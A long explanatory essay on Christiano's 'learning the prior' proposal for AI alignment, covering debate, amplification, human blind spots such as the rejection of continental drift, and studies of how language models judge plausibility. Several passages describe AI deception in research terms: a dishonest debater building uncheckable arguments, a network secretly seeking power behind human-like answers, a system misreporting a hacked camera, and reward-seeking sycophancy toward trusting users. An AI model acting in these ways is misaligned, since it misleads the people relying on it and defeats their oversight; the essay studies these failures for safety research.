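Another reader pointed out that random sampling doesn't catch rare failures. Suppose engineers check N answers from a model and then use it for 10N more. If each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous, the model has about a 90 per cent chance of passing the check and a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme limits only average errors and that rare ones need a separate solution.

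### One best Z or a distribution

The score seems to select the single most probable Z, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Relying on it alone can give poor predictions. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 40 per cent and predicts rain, while two others have 30 per cent each and predict sunshine. The MAP estimate predicts rain, although the chance of sunshine is 60 per cent.

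Christiano wrote that he meant Z to express a whole distribution, and Barnes told Filan that the method is not meant to produce a point estimate. One of Christiano's examples is a Z that says a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. In this version, log Prior(Z) becomes minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far Z's distribution departs from the person's prior:

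KL = Σ q(h) × log₂[q(h) / p(h)]

Here p(h) is the person's prior for hypothesis h, q(h) is the probability Z gives it, and the sum is over all hypotheses. If Z puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the sum is log₂(1/p), so the original score is a special case. Suppose the person's prior for the reproduction number is uniform from 0 to 8. A Z that is uniform between 2 and 3 then gets a penalty of 3 bits, while one that is uniform between 2.50 and 2.51 gets 9.6 bits and so has to fit the data much better to be chosen.

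*Notes on Learning the Prior* replies that every concrete description of the scheme amounts to a MAP estimate, and that Christiano also called Z the set of assumptions that "works best on the historical data". The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the single document the search chooses can describe several hypotheses and give a probability for each. The harder problem is whether people can judge such a document reliably.

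### Amplification and debate

A guidebook to dogs might be short, but a Z containing everything a large network learns from billions of examples could fill a library. Christiano hoped that two methods of extending human judgement, amplification and debate, would let people use a Z they could never read in full.

Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones. Barnes's example is deciding where to go on holiday, which depends on the climate someone likes, the price of flights and whether their passport is ready. Engineers first train a model to imitate a person answering easy questions like these. They then give the model to the person as an assistant, so the two can answer harder questions together. Next they train a new model to imitate the pair, and repeat the process with the new model. Each round should produce a model that can handle questions one level more complicated.

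In debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. One copy might recommend a destination, the other might object that the passport won't be ready, and the first might answer that a faster passport service costs less than the flight to the alternative. The judge sees only the points in dispute. If a question split into five sub-questions, and each of those split into five more, there would be nearly ten million at the tenth level, but a debate would follow only one path down to them. If a capable opponent picks the weakest point and the judge finds nothing wrong there, the judge has reason to trust the rest.

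Debate works badly for knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. Barnes imagines two debaters who disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One has found from experience that using conservation of energy works better, and the other has found that using forces does. Neither has a step-by-step argument, and the judge can't go through all the training data for every such dispute. Learning the prior goes through the data once and records the result in Z, which both debaters can then quote.

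If Z were the size of a library, the debaters would argue about which label to predict for x if everything in Z were true, citing only the relevant passages. They could also debate Prior(Z), with one debater pointing out passages that people would find implausible. Nobody would have to write Z out in full, because another network could produce any part on request.

The scheme would inherit any weakness in debate. Barnes's group tested debate by having people who knew physics argue in front of judges who didn't. The group came to believe that a dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Barnes described this finding as "really not very solid" and wanted someone to test it properly.

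### Putting a probability on a library

To label one photo, people need only a few pages of Z, but Prior(Z) depends on all of it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating Prior(Z) by debate. One debater might say that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, because its first half has a probability of 10⁻¹³ and its second half, given the first, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷. The other might reply that the second half should have 10⁻¹¹. They then split the second half and repeat the process until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person can judge. If Z has a million sentences, this takes about twenty steps.

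Shah's suggestion appears in a discussion with Geoffrey Irving, who invented debate as an AI safety method. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving objects that the last step is harder than it looks, because the judge must say how probable the sentence is given everything else in Z. Suppose Z contains four versions of a sentence about huskies, differing only in details such as "big" for "large", and each has a probability of 0.9. They are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. A judge who treated them as independent would get 0.66. For a thousand rewordings, that judge would get less than one in 10⁴⁵, although the right answer is still about 0.9. Adding an unrelated sentence with the same probability, such as "Tomatoes are usually red", does lower the right answer, to about 0.81.

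Sorting the sentences into groups and counting each group once doesn't solve this. A network can generate a chain of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, so there is no clear place to divide it. Irving hoped people could instead work out the probability of Z from their judgements about small sets of sentences. He called this the n-way assumption, where n is the size of the largest set.

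*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the assumption can't be literally true. Consider the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Each is true half the time, any two are both true a quarter of the time, and all three are true a quarter of the time. If the third statement is "the roll is 2 or 3" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. A dishonest debater could quote the probabilities for pairs to make an impossible Z look plausible.

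Shah worried that more intelligent debaters would find more ways to exploit such cases. Irving replied that an approximation doesn't have to be exact if its errors stay within a known limit, because designers can then allow a safety margin. Nobody had shown that such a limit exists here. He also doubted that the whole scheme would work.

But Irving saw a possible benefit that ordinary debate lacks. His example came from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A model could recommend both policies in separate debates without either judge noticing the contradiction. If both answers had to follow from one Z that people could score as a whole, the contradiction should lower Z's score.

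### From text to annotated networks

Christiano first imagined that Z might be much larger than a neural network, with another network producing parts of it as needed. About a year later, he wrote that Z would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network that ordinary training would produce. In December 2021, he told Filan that the scheme was "completely screwed" if Z had to be text.

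His first reason was that a network with a billion weights might contain a detailed simulation. Searching for a text that lists a billion numbers is much harder than training the network, and even with the full text, a person might learn where every atom is without being able to tell where the people are. His second reason was that some knowledge is more like a skill. An image network might use the fact that a certain curve often belongs to a book, and describing many such associations would take an extremely long text.

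Barnes had already suggested that Z could be a network with written notes, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". Training would adjust the weights and the notes together, so that people found the combination plausible and could use it to label photos correctly. The network would handle the details of vision, so a blind person could label photos using the ears and tails it detected. A purely written Z would have to explain how to find them pixel by pixel.

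But the notes could be wrong. If a note described the snow detector as a husky detector, the labels for the training photos would be just as accurate. The human prior is supposed to catch this, because a husky detector that ignores ears, tail and fur looks suspicious. People must also give a low prior to a Z that is just an instruction to trust a large network's output, since it would fit the data very well without explaining anything.

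This version resembles microscope AI, a proposal by the researcher Chris Olah to study what a trained network has learned and use that knowledge without running the network. Both depend on putting everything a network has learned into a form people can understand. By late 2021, Christiano had also moved towards this problem and was working on ways to translate between an AI system's concepts and human ones.

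### What became of the proposal

Nobody has built a complete system that uses learning the prior. Barnes's explanation calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that the researchers had no version that seemed likely to work. In 2022 *Notes on Learning the Prior* asked, "Is it time to give up?" and left the question open. In June 2026 a commenter on a related project wrote that the idea seemed theoretically promising but underspecified, and said they knew of no experiments on it.

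In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to generalisation, training language models on documents about their intended behaviour before training them on examples. Two models given the same examples could learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This method changes the network's own inductive biases, whereas Christiano wanted generalisation to rely on people's judgements.

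The related project comes closer to a search for Z. Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, kept a language model's weights fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. They chose three tasks in which the model could earn reward by behaving badly. In one, it earned the most by agreeing with mistaken ideas only when the user seemed trusting. When the optimized instructions led to frequent bad behaviour, they usually described it in plain English. Models that learned similar behaviour through weight changes mentioned it less reliably in their written reasoning. Removing the harmful instructions reduced the bad behaviour and generally kept the legitimate improvements.

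These instructions resemble Z because they store what the system has learned as readable text. But they were selected by reward alone and checked for plausibility or honesty only afterwards, so the experiment did not test a human prior. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as changing the weights did. This fits Christiano's view that text cannot hold everything a network learns, although Biddulph and colleagues think better search methods could narrow the gap.

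## Whether such a system would inherit human blind spots

Learning the prior relies on human judgement to keep out rules like "a husky photo is a snowy photo". The same kind of judgement kept continental drift out of geology for fifty years. The argument that the scheme would repeat such mistakes has three premises:

1. The system ranks hypotheses partly by how plausible people find them.
2. People find some true hypotheses very implausible.
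3. The data do not always make up the difference.

If all three premises hold, the system will sometimes reject a true hypothesis that its designers would also have rejected. The first premise comes from Christiano's scoring rule. A reader of Barnes's explanation published a version of the second, objecting that people assign bad priors even to fairly simple statements and need science mainly for that reason. The third premise and the conclusion are inferences from the design rather than published arguments, and the figures used to test them are invented.

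### Where human judgement enters

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, confirms the first premise. It describes the scheme as a search for changes to people's picture of the world, with a penalty for changes they find improbable.

Barnes agreed with the reader that people are not great at assigning priors, but replied that nobody has a better prior than the best judgement of a person with AI help. If such people thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. But to do so safely, they would have to tell whether the network's odd preference reflects a truth or a misleading cue, such as snow in the background of training photos, and that requires the same judgement whose reliability is in doubt.

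Barnes also said that science seems to progress by collecting data, not by changing priors. Geology partly supports this, since magnetic stripes on the sea floor persuaded geologists that continents move after decades of argument had failed to. But somebody had to measure those stripes, whereas the prior would be learned from a fixed set of labelled examples. A set compiled from the geological journals of 1930 would have included plenty of fossil evidence but no magnetic stripes. If people chose what to measure based on their opinions, those opinions have already shaped the data.

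History supports the second premise, although nobody recorded numerical priors at the time. Which true hypotheses score badly also depends on whom the engineers ask. Someone looking at an atlas might have given continental drift a fair chance when most American geologists would not. Physicists would probably have rated quantum mechanics as more likely than the public would. Choosing different judges therefore changes the blind spots without removing them.

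The size of the penalty is uncertain too. If people only compare Zs in pairs and a strange one loses every time, the results show that its prior is lower but not by how much, so the network that learns from the comparisons has to estimate the difference. Asking people to state probabilities would create a different problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that if Z contains even one statement that is certainly false, the probability of the whole Z is zero. A judge who considered continental drift impossible, as Jeffreys did, would have to assign zero probability to any Z that included it, regardless of what else that Z contained.

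Some hypotheses might never reach the judges. Searching through long texts is hard, so *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* suggests having people propose hypotheses and training a model to imitate how they do it. Such a search would tend to miss hypotheses that people rarely think of. A freer search might find an unconceived alternative, which would be an advantage over a committee of geologists.

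### What enough data can do

The obvious reply is that data will overcome a low prior. With natural logarithms, the unit of log loss is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Suppose a strange but true Z has a prior one millionth as high as that of a familiar, false one. It starts ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats behind. Suppose it also predicts each case better by 0.01 nats on average, for example by giving the right answer a probability of 80.8 per cent where the familiar Z gives 80. The number of cases it needs to draw level is

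13.816 / 0.01 = 1,381.6

so it overtakes after about 1,382 cases. Christiano had in mind data sets with billions of examples. Over a billion independent cases, the same small advantage adds up to ten million nats, which would overcome almost any prior except zero. Shah mentioned a milder version of this reply to Irving, suggesting that misleading arguments about a prior might not matter because a slightly wrong prior makes little difference in practice.

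A whole theory may need more data than this, because it can contain many strange claims. If a Z contains a thousand, and the judge subtracts 13.8 nats for each even after accepting the others, the Z needs about 1.4 million cases. Judges may also penalize the same claim more than once. Irving's worry about reworded sentences applies here. A judge who treats four wordings of one strange claim as independent would subtract 55 nats instead of 13.8, and the Z would need 5,527 cases instead of 1,382. Both 1.4 million and 5,527 are small compared with a billion.

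Supporters of the familiar Z could also add a sentence saying that the data that don't fit are mistakes, much as Jeffreys dismissed the magnetic studies in 1959. If people gave that sentence a probability of one in a thousand, adding it would lower Z's log prior by only 6.9 nats. But the amended Z still has to predict the data, and careless measurement would be unlikely to produce matching stripes on both sides of a ridge, so the added sentence would also have to explain why the errors form that pattern.

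A low prior is therefore a weak reason to expect the system to inherit human blind spots. A system that can train on a billion examples in one run would overcome a low prior much faster than a profession that had to wait decades for the decisive measurements. Two other features of the scheme matter more.

### Where more data does not help

Sometimes two Zs fit all the past data equally well and disagree only about new questions. Each past case then adds the same amount to both scores, so the odds stay at a million to one however many cases there are. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns formulas of unlimited size, so no set of measured running times could settle whether it is true; only a proof could.

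Barnes built the husky example around such a tie, which the human prior is supposed to break. Relying on the prior gives the right answer in this case because the truth about huskies is ordinary, but the same procedure gives the wrong answer when the truth is strange.

A labelled photo of a husky on grass would also break the tie, but there may be no such label for the uncheckable questions that concerned Christiano most. Letting Z express a distribution helps only a little. The strange hypothesis then keeps a probability of one in a million, but answering unlabelled questions provides no evidence that could raise that probability.

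People also supply the likelihoods, since a network learns to imitate how they apply each Z to each case. If they understate how well the strange Z predicts the data, they reduce its advantage. Let r be the ratio of the strange Z's prior to the familiar one's, a its true advantage per case and e the amount by which people understate it. If a is greater than e, the number of cases it needs is

n = ln(1/r) / (a − e)

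With r at one in a million and a at 0.01 nats, small errors have large effects.

| Understatement per case (nats) | Advantage left (nats) | Cases needed to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1,382 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 2,764 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 13,816 |
| 0.01 | 0 | Never overtakes |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | Never overtakes, and falls further behind |

If people's judgements understate the strange Z by 0.02 nats per case, it is 27.6 nats behind after 1,382 cases, which means odds of about a trillion to one against it. After a million cases it is more than 10,000 nats behind. Nobody would notice the error by checking a few answers, because people would give the right answer a probability of about 79.2 per cent when a correct reading of the strange Z gives it 80.8 per cent.

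Barnes shows that the scheme gives the same result as a perfect Bayesian update using the people's prior and their way of working out likelihoods. It therefore combines the evidence correctly but inherits any mistakes in that prior or those likelihoods. Engineers can't fix these mistakes by training the second network to predict the labels better, because the rule that keeps hidden knowledge out of that network also keeps out corrections to human errors.

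Critics of continental drift made errors of this kind. Schuchert, for example, expected continents that had once been joined to share far more fossil species than he found. Suppose he judged that, if drift were true, so small an overlap had a probability of 1 in 100, when the correct figure was 1 in 2. Each fauna would then lower the log odds of drift by 3.9 nats more than it should. Four independent faunas with the same error would lower the odds more than a prior of one in a million would.

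Spelling out the consequences of a strange Z could protect it. For example, Z might include a sentence saying that species change after a continent splits, so faunas separated for long enough will share few species. If the judge can see that this follows from the rest of Z, the extra sentence corrects the likelihoods and barely lowers Z's prior. A judge who can't see it will lower the prior as if Z had made one more strange claim. Whether the correction works therefore depends on how much help the judge has.

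### A judge in 1920

Christiano hoped to use the reflective judgement people would reach through amplification or debate, rather than their first impressions. Continental drift is a useful test case for this hope, although nobody has run such an experiment and any answer is partly a guess.

Suppose a geologist in 1920 has assistants that can split up questions but know only what was in print. Asked whether the continents had moved, they would find evidence that the same land animals once lived on both sides of the Atlantic, that a wide land bridge could not have sunk, and that the material under the crust can flow. Putting these findings together would have helped the case for continental drift, because geologists who believed in sunken continents often ignored the conflict with isostasy. The assistants would then ask whether people would know by now what moved the continents, if they had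 moved, and nobody had a well-founded answer to that question.

The verdict could depend entirely on how likely the judge thinks it is that the cause of a real drift would still be unknown. Suppose the judge starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of sunken land bridges over drift, then assigns a Bayes factor of 100 for drift to the gravity measurements and an independent factor of 50 to the traces of ancient ice. The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of drift. If the judge thinks there was an even chance that the cause would still be unknown, the missing force halves these odds, and the probability of drift is about 71 per cent. If the judge puts that chance at one in a thousand, the odds become 200 to 1 against drift.

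Debate would help if one side attacked the right assumption. A debater arguing against continental drift could present a calculation like Jeffreys's, and a judge checking it line by line would find no error. The other debater would have to point out that it covered only known forces, which was possible with the knowledge of 1920. A debater who had thought of convection could have made a much stronger case. But an assistant that had learned its geology from the journals of the time might only have repeated geologists' objections more fluently.

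Researchers who work on debate recognise that the method depends on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input among the conditions the method needs. Irving asks first whether the answer would be safe if people followed every branch of the argument, which would take an impossible amount of work, and second whether training for debate leads to that answer. He notes that if people are systematically biased, the method can fail on the first question regardless of the training.

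*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) looks for methods that still work when people are wrong about an unknown fraction ε of questions. The AI researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Someone designing such a method in 1920 would have had trouble answering. Most errors about continental drift clustered around what rock can do over millions of years, and asking more geologists would have produced the same errors.

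A judge with this kind of help would probably have taken continental drift more seriously than most geologists did in 1926, perhaps seriously enough to pay for tests. The judge seems likely to have accepted drift only if the assistants knew more than geologists did, or if the judge was unusually willing to accept a theory whose cause had not been discovered. If the assistants already knew about plate tectonics, the judge would mostly have been deciding whether to trust them.

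### Truths that do not fit human concepts

Geologists could at least understand the claim that continents move. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021) considers an AI system whose model of the world contains things with no counterpart in the human one. To answer a question, the system has to translate its description of the situation into human terms, which loses information.

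His example is an AI that models bacteria and a person who does not. When the AI's model is translated into the person's terms, everything the bacteria do looks like noise. The person sees only that Alice is sick and that sickness behaves unpredictably. Physicians in the 1840s were in much the same position when they attributed falling death rates to unpredictable fluctuations in epidemics.

Learning the prior would have trouble with such a truth because people must be able to judge Z and use it. If they can't apply an accurate Z, the likelihoods they assign using it will be poor, and a readable Z that treats sickness as partly random may score higher. Barnes was similarly unsure how anyone could help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold.

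Christiano asked whether losing this information would be dangerous. He imagined an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. In human terms, people still seem to be in control, but computers made of these machines actually steer the future. He first expected this to be a severe problem, but tentatively decided it was probably tolerable. He argued that events people can't understand are "only problematic if they have consequences we do understand".

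Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains so that those people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each event looks random, but an honest AI could report that the events together favour paperclips, without explaining the machines. People could also ask their AI systems to keep them safe and leave their options open while they learn more.

The cholera case supports Christiano's argument up to a point. Snow showed, without seeing a bacterium, that one water company's customers were dying far more often than another's. An honest adviser who could predict that clean water would save thousands of lives would have told Londoners what they most needed to know, but they still would not have learned that bacteria exist. Christiano's argument is about avoiding disaster, and he allows that people may remain ignorant of a great deal.

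It also requires the system to report the consequences truthfully, and Christiano was more worried about that. Suppose someone hacks a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The intended answer is that there is no cat. But the system might have learned to predict the video, work out what a person watching it would conclude, and answer that there is a cat. This method might be simpler to learn because it doesn't have to translate between the two pictures of the world, although Christiano wasn't very confident of that. The answers could then reflect human blind spots even if no human prior had influenced what the system believed.

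*Eliciting latent knowledge* superseded his essay and assumed for the sake of argument that AI assistants would honestly help people do science. Even then, it argues, people's reflective judgement could lag behind the best predictions, because training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire some knowledge than doing science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might cost much less to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

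The report then considers learning the prior as a way to close this gap, but finds another difficulty. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with cameras and mechanical defences. The best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted that model could predict what the cameras would show, but might not be able to say whether the diamond was still in the vault. In this case people accept the truth rather than reject it as absurd, but they can't use it to answer their own questions.

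Christiano and his colleagues were looking for worst cases, but they thought it plausible that AI systems would reason in familiar terms. They considered a new theory of fundamental physics a relatively easy kind of mismatch, because scientists can trace how the new entities make up the old ones. They worried more about messy differences that people might not recognise as concepts.

Continental drift, germ theory and quantum mechanics look like easy cases by this standard. A geologist who learns about plates, for example, still knows what a continent is. Historians can study only truths that somebody eventually managed to state, so they cannot tell from the historical record how common it is for a truth to remain unstated.

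### The price of excluding strange hypotheses

A defender of the scheme can accept all this and reply that safety justifies losing some truths. The human prior also excludes the snow rule, instructions to trust an unexplained network, and perhaps reasoners with hidden goals. Suppose a thousand strange Zs fit the data as well as a familiar one does, and that five are true, one is dangerous, and the rest are false but harmless. Excluding them all is worthwhile if the dangerous one would do more harm than the five true ones would do good. This condition is easily met if the harm could be catastrophic.

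Published discussions come close to this defence without stating it in these terms. Irving hoped that a system could stop and admit uncertainty at questions that people and their assistants can't resolve, because the questions they can resolve would be enough to make it useful. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he also described the option of letting the system act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

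A system is penalized much less for being uncertain about a true hypothesis than for rejecting it. If it gives the hypothesis a probability of one half, it loses 0.7 nats when the truth comes out, compared with 13.8 if it gives a probability of one in a million. Saying "I don't know" about continental drift would have left geologists with a reason to investigate it. However, the score doesn't by itself lead the system to express this uncertainty, because a strange Z that scores worse than a familiar one is dropped unless the winning Z mentions it.

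The defence also works only if the dangerous hypotheses are the ones people find strange. The prior screens for implausibility, not danger, so a harmful Z that reads like common sense would pass. Choosing a human-approved Z could also exclude strange but true hypotheses and still leave the system dangerous. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites Shah's warning that a network trained to generalise as people do might secretly seek power, and give human-like answers only as a means to get it.

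Competition could also undermine the bargain. *Eliciting latent knowledge* looks for methods that cost little more than ordinary training, so that companies have no economic reason to take the riskier route. If a cautious system misses profitable truths, its developers may lose customers to a rival whose system has no human prior and uses the hypotheses the cautious one excluded.

The damage also depends on which correct hypothesis is rejected. Rejecting continental drift held back geology for decades but probably did little direct harm. Doctors in Vienna found it hard to believe that their own hands were killing patients, and leaving that hypothesis untested would have led to hundreds of deaths a year.

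## What language models show so far

Nobody has built a system that uses learning the prior, so there is no direct evidence that one would repeat human mistakes. But an AI system can acquire human judgements of plausibility without any scoring rule. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and people write differently about things they believe and things they find absurd. Researchers have tested whether models pick up this difference and whether they use it as people do.

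### What models register as possible

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined the internals of eleven models with up to 13 billion weights. They used several versions of each sentence. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday nonsensical.

As a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, each marking a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers subtracted the list for one version of a sentence from the list for another, then averaged the differences over many pairs. The average gave them a direction in the space, for example from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

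In models with at least 2 billion weights, the method also worked on sentences from other studies. It did as well as comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences, and sometimes much better. Models learned to separate nonsense from everything else first, and improbable events from impossible ones last. Young children also have trouble with that last distinction, which is needed to avoid dismissing a strange but true hypothesis as impossible.

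The researchers then used the directions to predict how many people would call each scenario possible. For each prediction, they fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers about the other scenarios. These results come from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Estimate from internal directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
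| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Nearly half the people thought that nobody could stay awake for five days, although a Californian schoolboy, Randy Gardner, stayed awake for eleven in the winter of 1963-64. The estimate from the internal directions is also well short of certainty. Because the researchers fitted it to human answers, it shows that the network holds enough information to reproduce people's judgements, including some mistaken ones, but not how much the network relies on that information. The scenarios were also everyday ones, unlike hypotheses about the Earth's mantle.

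### Valid or merely believable

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion.

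*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 arguments of this kind, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table shows how often one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, judged validity correctly.

| Argument | Conclusion | Correct when answering at once | Correct after step-by-step reasoning |
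|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |

The researchers measured the bias by averaging the accuracy gap between the two rows for valid arguments and the gap between the two rows for invalid ones. The result is 0 if believability has no influence and 1 if it fully determines the model's answers. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it wrote out its reasoning first. For a newer model, Qwen3-14B, the score fell from 0.213 to less than 0.02.

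They also found similar directions for "valid" and "true" inside the models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models above. Directions for unrelated judgements, such as whether a request was harmless, scored close to zero. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal numbers while it was judging validity flipped many of its verdicts, so the overlap can cause errors. The researchers then subtracted the average internal state for judging truth from the one for judging validity and used the difference as a correction, which cut Qwen2.5-32B's bias to 0.072.

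Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the answers but did not measurably separate the two directions. Shtulman and Young's students likewise became more accurate but no faster after a science tutorial, as if the competing answer were still there.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse the two ideas because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises. The confusion could matter for scientific hypotheses, because a judge that cannot set aside disbelief in a hypothesis may get its likelihoods wrong, as critics of continental drift and of Snow's theory of cholera did. The experiments tested short logical puzzles, and nobody has shown that the same bias distorts a model's reasoning about a whole theory. If it does, the improvement from step-by-step reasoning is encouraging, because current models usually reason this way on hard problems.

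### A contrary result from Turkish

Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, found that language models used plausibility much less than people do. The test used sentences like "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong." Either person could have run away, but the model has more reason to avoid reporters than the bodyguard does. In Turkish, the descriptive clause comes before both nouns, and the grammar allows it to describe either one.

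Some sentences made the person named first in the English version more plausible, and others the person named second. Among 86 Turkish speakers, the share who chose the person named first rose from 26.3 per cent to 65.2 per cent when plausibility favoured that reading, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. Karakaş then compared the probabilities that three language models gave to continuations fitting each reading. The shifts were 0 points for a Turkish version of GPT-2, 10 for a small model adapted to Turkish, and −20 for Qwen3-30B, which moved in the wrong direction.

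None of the models' shifts was statistically significant, and the figure for Qwen3-30B comes from only twenty sentences. There was a significant effect on a finer measure of how strongly that model preferred each reading, but it was again in the wrong direction. The tasks also differed, since people answered a question while only probabilities were compared for the models.

These results don't necessarily contradict the findings from inside the models, because a network can contain information about what is plausible and still fail to use it when a sentence requires it. But they do count against the idea that models' judgments of plausibility always match people's. A model's output could reflect people's sense of what is absurd in one task but not in another, so engineers would have to test for inherited blind spots in the task they care about.

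### Models as judges of hypotheses

Scientists increasingly use language models to propose hypotheses, and often use other models to choose among them. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested how well models choose, using 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model received a summary of earlier work, the research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. Choosing at random would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

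The researchers asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to name the five most plausible candidates in order. It put the paper's hypothesis first in 16.6 per cent of cases and in the top five in 41.7 per cent, compared with 31.25 per cent for random choice.

They tested seven smaller models by measuring how improbable each candidate's wording was under the model, rather than by asking for its opinion. The measure was the average of −log P over the pieces of words in the candidate, where P is the probability the model gave to each piece before seeing it. The candidate with the lowest average counted as the model's choice. By this measure the small models were right 33 per cent of the time on average. A variant that skips the usual conversion into probabilities did equally well on average, but ranged from 13.5 per cent for one model to 53.1 per cent for another. The highest figure is the best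 of 14 combinations of model and measure, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

Rajwal and colleagues also report that GPT-5 ranked the right hypothesis above a given rival only 37.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. But GPT-5 named only five candidates, and the calculation ranked the right one last whenever it was not among them. If those cases are instead spread evenly over places 6 to 16, the figure rises to about 57 per cent, which is better than chance but still below the 69 to 74 per cent that the small models achieved with ordinary probabilities.

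The small models may have done well for reasons unrelated to science. Experts wrote the correct hypotheses, which may read more smoothly than the alternatives. It is less likely that the models remembered the papers, since the papers date from 2024 or later and the most successful model's training text ended in December 2023. Testing one large model with one prompt also gives little evidence of how well other models or prompts would do.

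A bigger problem is that the test counts as correct the hypothesis that the paper's scientists "actually pursued", which reflects a human judgement of what was worth testing. Published hypotheses have usually survived some test, so being the right answer is also some evidence that a hypothesis is true. But a model could score perfectly by learning what experts in each field tend to try.

If someone had built the same test from American geology papers of the 1920s, and it had asked why the same fossil animals occur in Brazil and Africa, a model would usually have scored a point for choosing a sunken land bridge and lost one for choosing moving continents, the correct explanation. Rajwal and colleagues plan a follow-up with unpublished hypotheses, so the models could not answer from memory, but it would compare the models' rankings with experts' rankings and so measure agreement with people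 even more directly.

The researchers criticise models that act as judges for favouring conventional ideas, but their own method scores hypotheses by how surprising their wording is and ranks the more predictable ones higher. A search for surprising hypotheses would reverse that ranking. A better test would mix findings that surprised experts and later held up with equally surprising claims that failed. Without the failed claims, a judge could get a perfect score by approving every surprising claim.

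### Models with no knowledge of the future

A modern language model is a poor subject for experiments on continental drift because its training data shows that the theory was eventually accepted. Telling it to pretend it is 1912 doesn't reliably keep that knowledge out of its answers. Several groups have therefore trained historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

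The largest model of this kind described so far is talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's library. For his project Machina Mirabilis, the developer Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens of mostly pre-1900 text, then on old physics texts, and finally on tasks meant to encourage discovery.

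One purpose of these models is to run what some researchers call the Einstein test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with no knowledge after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In a fuller version of the test, experts choose a past breakthrough and give the system only what people knew beforehand. The system can request any experiment that was possible at the time, and the experts compare its answer with the historical one. The experts must also describe the problem without hints. If the prompt mentions only the three observations that turned out to matter, the system no longer has to pick them out from all the others, which is much of the problem.

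The makers of talkie and TypewriterLM have not reported running this test. In a more limited test, Levine and colleagues used talkie to measure how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. The scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They roughly measure how strange the future looked from 1930, although unfamiliar names and words could raise them as easily as implausible events.

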